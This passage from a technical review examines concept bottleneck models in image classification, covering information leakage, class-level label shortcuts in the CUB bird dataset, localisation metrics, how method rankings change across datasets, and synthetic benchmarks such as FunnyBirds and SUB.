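Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. Part of the drop occurs because small patches also make the concepts harder to recognise. A striped wing or a long bill may not fit inside one, and concept accuracy fell at every step. The networks also differ in more than patch size. The drop from 72% to 43% is the most informative, because concept accuracy fell by only about five points.

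The model with 33-pixel patches comes close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model's scores carry about as much information as the concepts. But that model learned from class-level labels. The same design trained on the workers' labels is a fairer comparison, and it reached only 25%. A score near 37.5% also doesn't show that the information comes from the right parts of the bird.

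Adding the class error to training made the 33-pixel model's concept scores better at predicting species, with accuracy rising from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The comparison covered only 33-pixel patches, so the effect may differ in larger networks.

In a standard CBM, a longer feature vector can push many concept scores towards 0 or 1 at once, whatever its direction. In a separate experiment, fixing the lengths of both the feature and concept vectors reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but left concept accuracy almost unchanged. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the feature vector's length carries information about the species. However, fixing the lengths also squeezes the scores into a narrow range, which alone could make the species harder to predict.

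### The head as a substitute for the rest of the bird

A small patch lets us trace a score to an exact place without an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model once with class-level labels and once with per-image labels. For each concept, they checked whether the best-matching patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint. They counted only concepts that were present, that the model had predicted, whose keypoint was visible, and whose annotator was at least fairly sure.

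| Part | Correct with class-level labels | Correct with per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail. This works for those labels because a bird's head is usually enough to identify the species. The score of 0.80 for head concepts may therefore reflect a general reliance on the head more than good localisation.

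Per-image labels made the results more balanced but not good. A randomly placed point would be close enough to a given keypoint about 7% of the time. Both models did worse than that on legs, and the per-image model did about the same as chance on tails. A stricter test checked whether the patch for a concept such as "black wing" was closer to the wing than to another part for which the dataset has the same attribute. The scores were 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with per-image labels, compared with 0.5 for chance.

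Because the design was the same in both cases, this is the audit's best evidence about the labels, but it applies only to a model built for the audit. The joint CBM and the concept embedding model have no comparable patches to trace.

### Blurring the evidence

Blurring can be used to test any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that matched each concept and measured how far the concept score fell. They compared this with the effect of blurring a random area or an unrelated part. Both models in the table were trained on class-level labels.

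| Model | Range of scores | Fall with right part blurred | Random area | Unrelated part | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |
| 33-pixel patch model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |

The embedding model's score fell by only 0.034 when the relevant part was blurred, barely more than when an unrelated part was blurred. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who looked only at the concept scores would have little idea why the prediction changed.

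The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models use different networks, crops and score ranges. Scores between 0 and 1 can also hide large internal changes. If the value the network converts into a score falls from 6 to 4, the score falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This could explain why 0.034 is so small, but not why the right part mattered barely more than an unrelated one.

The patch model responded much more strongly to blurring, but mainly for concepts of the head. Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the model's scores by 0.755 for concepts of the head and by 0.135 for concepts of other parts.

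### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. Concept lists are usually incomplete, which means that the photograph x contains information about the class y that the concepts c lack:

I(y; x | c) > 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A CBM without leakage can't use this extra information, however good its concept predictions are.

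The main demonstration uses CUB-Incomplete, the variant with 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid CBM, whose class predictor also receives 500 values with no assigned meaning, reached 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid also kept its advantage when a simulated user corrected the concepts.

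Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra values r must supply what the concepts leave out, so that I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). And the information that each concept provides about the class must stay in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for class errors made when every concept is set to its labelled value. With the penalty, the hybrid model shared an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species with the independent CBM, compared with 2.0 without it.

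This is a strong argument when the list is too short, since avoiding leakage in this example lowers accuracy by about 26 points and doesn't make the explanation more complete. But the experiments use class-level labels, so the simulated user enters values typical of the species rather than those visible in the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga also treats shortcuts as a separate problem that affects neural networks in general. The defence therefore doesn't apply to a model that predicts tail colour from the head.

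Whether the full set of 112 concepts is enough to identify a species depends on the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this version of CUB as complete because every species has its own list of concepts, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. Both are right, because the class-level lists are complete but the per-image labels are not. A model that describes only what is visible in the image may well need extra information to name the species, and the class-level lists hide that need.

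There is also a question about how safe benign leakage is. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = expected class error after correcting S − expected class error before

They prove that this can be arbitrarily large even when the condition on each concept's information holds exactly and the condition on the extra values is as close to holding as one likes. Suppose a model wrongly gives a redstart a low "black throat" score, but its extra values compensate and it still predicts the correct species. If a user raises the score, the extra values stay the same, and the model may now predict another species.

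Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote this later paper, had already noted that the two conditions are not enough unless the class predictor uses the information properly. The proof therefore limits the defence but does not overturn it. In practice, however, users rarely correct every concept, and Verghese and colleagues found that the penalty from the earlier paper reduced harm when all were corrected, but not reliably when only some were. The harm from partial corrections fell substantially when they added a penalty for any single correction that increases the class error.

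### Which faults come from the labels and which from the models?

An experiment with playing cards helps separate the two. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary CBMs on computer-generated images of three cards. Each concept was a particular card, such as the four of clubs, and the class was the type of poker hand. When the cards varied from image to image, 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the correct card.

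In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. This made the labels class-level, but they were still true of every image. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, yet for most concepts the attribution no longer fell mainly on the right card. The two and four of hearts, for instance, appeared only together, so a model could not learn which was which. The four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand, was one of the few concepts whose attribution still fell mainly on the right card.

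Class-level labels can therefore cause shortcuts even when every label is correct. The card images are an extreme case, with only six combinations of concepts compared with 200 in CUB. But the keypoint results also support this conclusion, because changing only the labels greatly reduced the reliance on the head. Both this reliance and the high concept accuracy a model can get from it are due mainly to CUB's class-level labels.

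CUB's per-image labels have a weaker version of the same problem. The concept embedding model trained on them agreed with the workers' labels on 79.8% of test pairs but with the class-level lists on 84.1%, although it never trained on those lists. A model can't predict a worker's random mistakes from the photograph, so it probably learns what workers usually report for birds that look similar. With more accurate labels for each photograph, training would more strongly reward relying on the part itself.

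The bypass in concept embedding models is a design fault. It was larger with per-image labels than with class-level ones, so better labels alone are unlikely to remove it. The drop in concept accuracy under joint training comes from the training method, since the labels stayed the same.

Even in models that never use CUB's attribute labels, concept scores depend only weakly on the bird part the concept describes. Jeon and colleagues tested three label-free CBMs, using concept names that GPT-4o wrote. They blacked out the box around each concept's part and measured how much of the concept score remained. The table shows the averages.

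| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87.2% | 93.6% | 80.9% |
| VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label concepts | 90.4% | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| Locality-aware CBM, their own model | 79.3% | 88.4% | 65.8% |

This weakness isn't specific to CUB, since more of the score remained on the ImageNet animals than on CUB. But the percentages overstate it. For the label-free CBM on CUB, the score fell from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, while the value it is computed from fell by about 40%. Jeon and colleagues report no results for blacking out an unrelated area, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from hiding the right part in particular.

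*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that isolates leakage from the model by shuffling the concept labels. Each training image keeps its class but receives the concept labels of another image chosen at random. These labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that relies only on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a label-free CBM leaked strongly because its class predictor could still use class information in the exact concept scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

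## Does the ranking of methods change when the dataset changes?

Someone who picks a method because it did best on CUB assumes that it will also do well on other images. Two benchmarks from 2026 make it possible to check this assumption by running the same methods on several datasets. An older experiment addressed a simpler version of the question by changing only the probe dataset while keeping the classifier and explanation method fixed.

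### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained a single ResNet-18 classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two probe datasets, ADE20K with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. Both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts. They tried three ways of producing an explanation:

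- A logistic regression predicts the classifier's output from the true concept labels, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.
- NetDissect names a neuron after the concept whose regions best match the areas that activate the neuron.
- Concept activation vectors give each concept a direction in the classifier's features.

All three methods gave different results for the two datasets. With ADE20K, the regression explained the class "hockey arena" with the concepts "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, it used "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", the top concept was "field" with ADE20K and "tire" with Pascal. The Pascal explanation also included "dog".

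NetDissect gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both ADE20K and Pascal. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the concept from the other dataset usually scored too low to count as a match. Some of the remaining neurons got names that were similar but not identical, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

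Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined and compared each concept's two vectors, one from each dataset. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only about 0.08. Yet on images from their own dataset, both sets of vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time.

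Some of that difference would probably appear even if the dataset stayed the same. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of images, so vectors from two halves of ADE20K might not match closely either. The mismatch is still a practical problem because Kim and colleagues test whether a concept matters by multiplying the class gradient by the concept's vector, and two nearly unrelated vectors for "rock" can easily produce opposite results.

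Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the images contain. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but note that few probe datasets exist. They tested each method on only one classifier, so the size of the effect may differ for other classifiers.

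### Six models on three datasets

The probe experiment concerns what an explanation contains, not whether the ranking of methods changes with the dataset. Alshami and colleagues published the scores needed to check the ranking for six CBMs. The correlations between datasets in this section are this report's own calculations from published scores.

The table shows each model's EPG, the share of positive attribution inside the annotated region, calculated from Grad-CAM maps. Ranks are in brackets. The autoregressive CBM predicts concepts in sequence, so later predictions can use earlier ones. The two stochastic CBMs model how concepts vary together, one estimating this separately for each image and the other once for the whole dataset.

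| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 0.403 (1) | 0.145 (3) | 0.066 (3) |
| Autoregressive CBM | 0.376 (2) | 0.164 (2) | 0.074 (1) |
| Stochastic CBM, per image | 0.371 (3) | 0.135 (5) | 0.067 (2) |
| Stochastic CBM, whole dataset | 0.344 (4) | 0.141 (4) | 0.062 (5) |
| Standard CBM | 0.280 (5) | 0.112 (6) | 0.064 (4) |
| Minimal CBM | 0.260 (6) | 0.174 (1) | 0.056 (6) |

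Minimal CBM is last on CUB, first on PartImageNet and last again on Pascal-Part. The formula for Spearman's correlation between two rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. For CUB and PartImageNet, going down the table, the differences are −2, 0, −2, 0, −1 and 5. Their squares add up to 34, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 34) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.03

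For CUB and Pascal-Part, the squares add up to only 8, and ρ is about 0.77. For PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, ρ is about −0.14.

The rankings of the six models on CUB and PartImageNet have a correlation of only 0.03, mostly because Minimal CBM ranks very differently on the two datasets. It accounts for 25 of the 34 points in the sum of squared rank differences. The other five models keep a similar order, with a correlation of 0.80.

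Minimal CBM may have jumped in the ranking because it learned the concepts much better on PartImageNet than on the other two datasets. It predicted 98% of the concepts correctly on PartImageNet but only 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part, the two datasets where it ranked last. The other five models reached at least 95% on all three. Alshami and colleagues list one set of training settings for Minimal CBM, which may have suited PartImageNet better. Its poor concept learning did not show in its class accuracy, which was the highest of the six on both CUB and Pascal-Part.

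The correlations also depend on how the tester makes the attribution maps.

| Pair of datasets | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB and PartImageNet | 0.03 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| CUB and Pascal-Part | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| PartImageNet and Pascal-Part | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For the two methods other than Grad-CAM, the rankings on the two part datasets are closer to each other than either is to the ranking on CUB. That would make sense if the CUB scores used outlines of the whole bird. However, none of the nine correlations reaches the 0.89 needed for significance with six models. Many of the score differences behind the rankings are also tiny. On Pascal-Part, the best and worst Grad-CAM scores differ by only 0.018.

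### Twelve methods on six datasets

Yan and colleagues compared their model, EA-CBM, with twelve other CBMs on six datasets. The table shows CTS for six of the twelve. CTS is the share of cases in which a window around the map's peak overlaps the annotated region. The ranks in brackets exclude EA-CBM. PGCM matches segmented parts of the image to learned examples of each concept.

| Method | CUB | PACO | Pascal-Part | MonuMAI | FunnyBirds | CelebA |
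|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 56.2 (1) | 52.0 (4) | 55.7 (7) | 64.5 (1) | 88.2 (1) | 85.9 (4) |
| Joint CBM | 53.1 (2) | 45.1 (9) | 59.5 (1) | 49.5 (10) | 69.7 (6) | 86.4 (3) |
| PGCM | 51.7 (3) | 46.2 (8) | 50.9 (10) | 62.2 (4) | 60.4 (10) | 73.0 (9) |
| Concept embedding model | 47.2 (4) | 52.7 (3) | 56.2 (6) | 62.4 (3) | 77.5 (2) | 86.8 (2) |
| Label-free CBM | 34.3 (tied 7) | 55.5 (2) | 57.6 (4) | 63.8 (2) | 66.5 (7) | 91.3 (1) |
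| VLG-CBM | 22.4 (12) | 30.3 (12) | 56.5 (5) | 44.7 (12) | 61.8 (8) | 17.5 (12) |

Some of these changes in rank mean little. On Pascal-Part, the top seven methods are within 3.8 points of each other, and the concept embedding model's score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three training runs, so Sequential CBM's fall from first on CUB to seventh on Pascal-Part is less important than it looks. The change for VLG-CBM is clearer. It trails the best of the twelve methods by 34 points on CUB but by only 3 on Pascal-Part, and its scores varied by less than a point between runs.

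The next table shows how the ranking of all twelve methods on CUB correlates with their ranking on each of the other datasets. Yan and colleagues ran everything with two versions of CLIP's image network, the larger ViT-L/14 and the older ResNet-50. The last column uses concept mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs that show a given concept above those that don't, averaged over all concepts.

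| Dataset compared with CUB | CTS, ViT-L/14 | CTS, ResNet-50 | Concept prediction, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACO | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| MonuMAI | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| FunnyBirds | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| CelebA | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

For localisation, all ten correlations are positive, so a method that does well on CUB is somewhat more likely to do well elsewhere. But most of the correlations are weak. With twelve methods, a correlation must be at least about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Only FunnyBirds and CelebA reach that threshold, and only with ViT-L/14. The rankings for concept prediction agree better on average, partly because two label-free methods are at or near the bottom on every dataset.

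With ViT-L/14, the ranking of methods on CUB agrees with the rankings on the other datasets about as well as those rankings agree with each other. The average correlation is 0.46 for pairs that include CUB and 0.45 for the ten pairs that don't. The lowest correlation is −0.23, between Pascal-Part and MonuMAI. Standardising on Pascal-Part would have caused a bigger problem than standardising on CUB. With ResNet-50, CUB looks unusual, with an average correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.48 for the other pairs.

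Changing the image network also reorders the methods. When only the network changes, the two CUB rankings have a correlation of 0.46. The average over all six datasets is 0.44, so changing the network disturbs the ranking about as much as changing the dataset does. One cause is failed training. With ResNet-50, the joint CBM identified only 3.5% of CUB species correctly, and it fell from second to tenth in the CTS ranking.

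Two studies can rank the same models differently even on the same dataset. Alshami and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both tested a jointly trained CBM, a concept embedding model and Minimal CBM on Pascal-Part. Of the three, the concept embedding model came first on Alshami and colleagues' Grad-CAM scores, followed by the joint CBM and then Minimal CBM. In Yan and colleagues' main results, the joint CBM came first and the concept embedding model last. The studies used different scores, networks and selections of images, and on CUB they also used different labels, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most.

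Someone who had only the CUB results would have done fairly well by choosing the winner, sequential CBM. It is also the best of the twelve methods on MonuMAI and FunnyBirds, has the best average rank, and is never more than 5.4 points behind the leader. Choosing the runner-up, joint CBM, would have been riskier. It is the best method on Pascal-Part, but its gap to sequential CBM grows from 3.1 points on CUB to 15.0 on MonuMAI and 18.5 on FunnyBirds.

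### Whether the concepts are enough to identify the class

The largest reversal between datasets is in class accuracy, and it clearly stems from the difference between "hard" and "soft" CBMs. A hard CBM gives the class predictor only a yes or no for each concept, while a soft one passes on scores or vectors. In Alshami and colleagues' comparison, the autoregressive CBM and the two stochastic ones are hard, and the other three are soft.

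| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Hard CBMs | Soft CBMs | Network without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

A hard bottleneck doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on CUB, but it reduces accuracy on PartImageNet by more than 60 percentage points. Even perfect knowledge of PartImageNet's 40 concepts would give only about 12% accuracy, so the hard CBMs are close to the limit, and the soft ones must get most of their accuracy from other information about the class. Ranking models by accuracy on PartImageNet would therefore reward this leakage.

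Alshami and colleagues' leakage score supports the same conclusion. It measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does. The hard CBMs leaked almost nothing on any dataset, and the soft ones leaked more on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB.

The number of concepts per class doesn't fully explain the pattern. Hard bottlenecks do worse on Pascal-Part than on CUB, even though Pascal-Part has more than four concepts per class and CUB has about 0.6. Performance depends on whether the concepts distinguish the classes. Four of Pascal-Part's 20 classes have no part concepts, so a hard bottleneck has little information with which to identify them, whereas CUB's class-level concept lists identify every species.

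The good result for hard bottlenecks on CUB therefore depends on using class-level concept labels. With per-image labels, which identify the species far less reliably, the same models would probably lose much of their accuracy. Someone who tested only on the usual 112 class-level concepts could wrongly conclude that hard bottlenecks don't reduce accuracy.

### Concept type, part size and settings

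Differences in the concepts probably explain some of the changes in the localisation rankings. In PACO and Pascal-Part, as Yan and colleagues use them, every concept is a part, such as a wheel. In CUB, most concepts are attributes of a part, such as a striped wing. The four label-free methods have an average rank of about 5 on PACO and Pascal-Part but 9 on CUB. They rely on models trained on images and text from the web, which may well recognise wheels better than striped wings. This explanation is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

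Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were harder to recognise than classes, with a larger gap for CUB than for Broden. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts from a network's features, and compared the results with how well the models being explained recognised the classes. The scores are average precision, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable. The median was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species, compared with 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. When species are so much easier to recognise than concepts, a model has more to gain from recognising the species first, so CUB may reward this shortcut more than other datasets do.

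The mix of part sizes can decide which of two methods wins even within one dataset. ProtoCBM predicts concepts by comparing small areas of the image with learned examples. On MonuMAI, Yan and colleagues list hit rates by part size for one training run:

| Share of the image covered by the part | Concept embedding model | ProtoCBM |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| 1–2% | 45.3% | 64.1% |
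| 2–5% | 55.0% | 76.5% |
| 5–10% | 58.7% | 79.9% |
| 10–20% | 62.4% | 72.2% |
| Over 20% | 88.2% | 77.6% |

On MonuMAI, ProtoCBM wins in five of the six size groups, but the concept embedding model wins for the largest parts. The main results average over three runs and give every concept equal weight, and there the concept embedding model leads slightly, 62.4 to 61.8. If every photograph-concept pair has equal weight instead, ProtoCBM leads 68.4 to 63.1. On a building dataset with fewer large elements, ProtoCBM would probably lead under either average. The rates for single groups are rough, though, because MonuMAI's test set has only 684 photograph-concept pairs.

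A dataset can also affect which training settings look important. Alshami and colleagues varied the weight that training gives to concept errors from 0.001 to 1. As the weight increased, leakage in the soft CBMs changed little on CUB but fell steadily on PartImageNet. A developer who tuned this setting only on CUB would have no reason to choose a high value, and the resulting method could leak badly on a dataset with fewer informative concepts. A method can overfit to one dataset in this way without any misuse of the test images.

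### Results that hold across datasets

Large differences between methods tend to persist when the dataset changes. EA-CBM has the highest CTS on all six datasets, beating the best of the other twelve methods by between 8.6 points on CelebA and 42.2 on CUB. With ResNet-50, it still leads on all six, by 6.9 to 23.0 points.

This is good evidence that training on marked regions improves localisation in many domains. It is weaker evidence about the model's design, because EA-CBM trains on the same kind of regions that the score uses, and most of the other methods don't. When Yan and colleagues removed the three parts of the training that use regions, CTS fell by 35 to 81 points, which would have put the model among the bottom three of the thirteen on every dataset. PGCM, the main exception, also trained on region masks but did not do especially well, so having the regions is evidently not enough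 if training doesn't tie them closely to the concept scores.

Yan and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use attribution maps. They covered the concept's own region with a plain colour, then did the same to areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. The table shows how often covering the concept's own region had the larger effect. A model that didn't use location would score about 50%.

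| Model | CUB | PACO | Pascal-Part | MonuMAI | FunnyBirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-CBM | 96.1% | 78.2% | 94.2% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| PGCM | 83.7% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| ProtoCBM | 60.2% | 52.8% | 69.4% | 82.1% | 92.6% | 70.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 67.7% | 51.3% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 82.8% | 53.8% |

EA-CBM ranks first again, although its training also rewards this behaviour. The other methods stay in a fairly stable order, and PGCM is second on every dataset except FunnyBirds. Each figure comes from a single run.

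Testing only on CUB could mislead a researcher comparing ProtoCBM with the concept embedding model. The concept embedding model does better by CTS on all six datasets, but ProtoCBM does better in the covering test on every dataset except CUB, though only barely on PACO. A researcher who ran both tests only on CUB would find that both show the concept embedding model relying more on the right place, and would not see that the tests give opposite rankings on the other five datasets.

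Some weaknesses also appear on all three datasets. None of the twelve other methods exceeds a CTS of 60 on CUB, PACO or Pascal-Part, even though the score counts peaks that are only near the region. In Alshami and colleagues' results, high concept accuracy goes with low EPG on all three. The claim that CBMs often predict a concept without locating it therefore doesn't depend on CUB, although the exact scores vary by dataset.

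Alshami and colleagues found a similarly stable result when they deleted concepts from the bottleneck one at a time, starting with the most useful. They averaged the remaining class accuracy over the whole process, so a high value means the model still works without its most important concepts. The concept embedding model had the highest value on every dataset, with 0.47 on CUB, 0.50 on PartImageNet and 0.42 on Pascal-Part. The other models reached at most 0.12, 0.09 and 0.19 respectively. A gap that large is unlikely to be specific to one dataset, and it fits the evidence that this design spreads class information across its concept vectors.

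Some patterns also hold across datasets for CBMs that discover their own concepts. Two of the five that Alshami and colleagues tested use a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which breaks an image's features into many directions in nested groups, from coarse to fine. On CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, these two had the fewest concepts that mixed several visually distinct things. On COCO, one still ranked first, with 33% mixed concepts, but the other ranked third with 39%, just behind a model with 38%.

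### What studies of reused test sets can explain

Researchers have used CUB's 5,794 test photographs for many years, so some of its rankings might reflect luck or tuning on those images. Studies of ordinary image classification suggest that this risk is smaller than one might expect. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models changed little. Improvements on the old images came with slightly larger improvements on the new ones, whereas heavy tuning to the old test set would have made the new improvements smaller. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

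In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one test set throughout the contest and the organisers use a second, hidden set for the final ranking. In most competitions, the two scores were close, despite many rounds of submissions.

These results are reassuring about selecting methods on a fixed set of images, whether one researcher or a whole field does it, but they apply less directly to CBMs. The ImageNet models covered years of progress and differed widely in accuracy, so their ranking was easy to preserve. Many CBMs are only a few points apart, and CUB's test set is much smaller than ImageNet's.

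The new test sets had the same classes, similar images and labels made in nearly the same way. A similar test on CUB, with new photographs but the same class-level concept lists, would not detect a CBM that recognises the species and outputs that species' list.

Testing on new images of the same kind doesn't show whether a ranking carries over to another domain. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested that for ordinary classifiers in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*. They took models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained them further on six practical tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On several tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. A ranking can therefore hold on new, similar photographs but change on a different task. The difference in task is also the more likely explanation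 for the weak correlations between CUB and the other concept datasets.

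## Can generated images or automatic labels replace human annotation?

Comparing methods on more tasks requires more datasets with concept labels and regions. To avoid human annotation, a program can generate images and record what each one contains, or an existing vision model can label real photographs.

### Birds and shapes drawn by a program

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) builds cartoon-like birds from interchangeable parts. There are 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations. Fifty combinations, picked at random, serve as the species. To make an image, the program attaches a species' parts to a plain body and varies the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. Because the program places every part, it can output an exact mask of each one.

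The program can draw the same scene again without the beak, which no photographer can do. If f(x) is the model's output for the correct species, then

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

An explanation method does well if the importance it gives to each part correlates with these values. Raman and colleagues had to cover parts of real photographs with patches, which can disturb a model just because it saw no patches in training. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so training treats every species that matches the remaining parts as equally correct.

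Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their importance values assume the model handles each part separately. If a model could recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing only one would not change its output, so both would get an importance of zero.

Exact labels also don't prevent shortcuts. Eyes, feet, tail and wings can combine in 648 ways, and there are only 50 species. If each species' parts were chosen at random, about 47 species would have a combination of these four parts that no other species shares. A model could therefore work out which beak a bird has from its other parts. A tester can check for this by rendering some of the 2,542 unused combinations of all five parts and seeing whether the concept scores are still right.

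The birds in FunnyBirds look nothing like photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. That is a fair reason to keep the images simple when comparing explanation methods, but it doesn't make the scores a guide to performance on photographs. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the same sequential CBM localised concepts much better on FunnyBirds than on the photographs in CUB.

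In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) modeled their images on skin lesions instead of birds. Each of the 7,500 images shows a large shape, representing the lesion, on a black background. Smaller shapes inside it represent the signs a doctor would look for, and they can overlap, as real signs do. Combinations of these shapes determine which of two classes the image belongs to. For example, a hexagon with a star indicates the first class, and a star with a tripod the second. Two of the ten concepts, a cross and a line, are unrelated to the class. Another 6,000 images are for learning the concepts.

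Every concept in every image has a mask, but the mask is the smallest circle enclosing the shape, not the shape's outline. A line ten times as long as it is wide fills only about 13% of its circle, so a map could mostly highlight the area beside the line and still get a high EPG.

Lucieri and colleagues used the dataset to test localisation for concept activation vectors. Their best method slid a black patch across the image and recorded how much the concept score fell. The 2% of pixels with the highest values covered 68% of a concept's circle on average, compared with 38% for the better of two gradient methods. Localisation was best in the most complex of three networks, and they concluded that this network represented the concepts best. That conclusion depends on the measure used, because a linear classifier recognised the concepts least accurately in the same network, at 72.8% compared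 with 85.7% in the simplest one.

They also applied the method to CelebA's photographs of faces, using a network trained to classify gender. The maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general, never sideburns specifically. This judgement is based on examples because they had no masks for these photographs, but the result shows a kind of error that is easy to miss when the shapes in an image are placed at random.

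### Changing one attribute of a realistic bird

Researchers have to train a model on FunnyBirds or on Lucieri and colleagues' shapes before they can test it on them. SUB's realistic birds are instead meant for testing models already trained on CUB.

Its images come from FLUX, a text-to-image generator. Asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay. *SUB* gets around this by generating two images together, one of the Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. A generator of this kind starts from random noise and removes a little predicted noise at each step. Both images start from the same noise, and at each step their predictions ε and ε′ are partly merged:

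new εᵢ = (εᵢ + ε′ᵢ) / 2 where the two predictions are close, and εᵢ elsewhere

Here i is a position in the image. At first, every position counts as close. The rule then becomes stricter until the two images develop separately, and the second image is thrown away. Colours were the easiest to change and patterns the hardest. Patterns needed a particular species as the guide, such as a Song Sparrow for a striped breast.

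Most of what the generator produced never reached the dataset:

1. A classifier trained on CUB had to recognise all 20 ordinary test images that FLUX drew of a species. This left 33 species.
2. InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, had to identify an attribute on CUB with at least 90% accuracy. This left 45 attributes.
3. For each pair of a species and a new attribute, the generator made 500 images. InternVL checked them, and the 50 it was most confident about stayed.
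4. Volunteers looked at 40 images per attribute, and attributes or pairs that often failed were dropped.

The finished set has 768 pairs with 50 images each, or 38,400 images in total. The 45 concepts usually quoted for SUB are the candidates from the second step, and only 32 of them were kept.

SUB has two scores. S⁺ is the share of images in which the model predicts the inserted attribute, such as the yellow crown. S⁻ is the share in which it doesn't predict the removed one, such as the blue crown. When Alshami and colleagues tested their six CBMs this way in 2026, S⁺ was between 28% and 34%, and S⁻ was between 50% and 61%.

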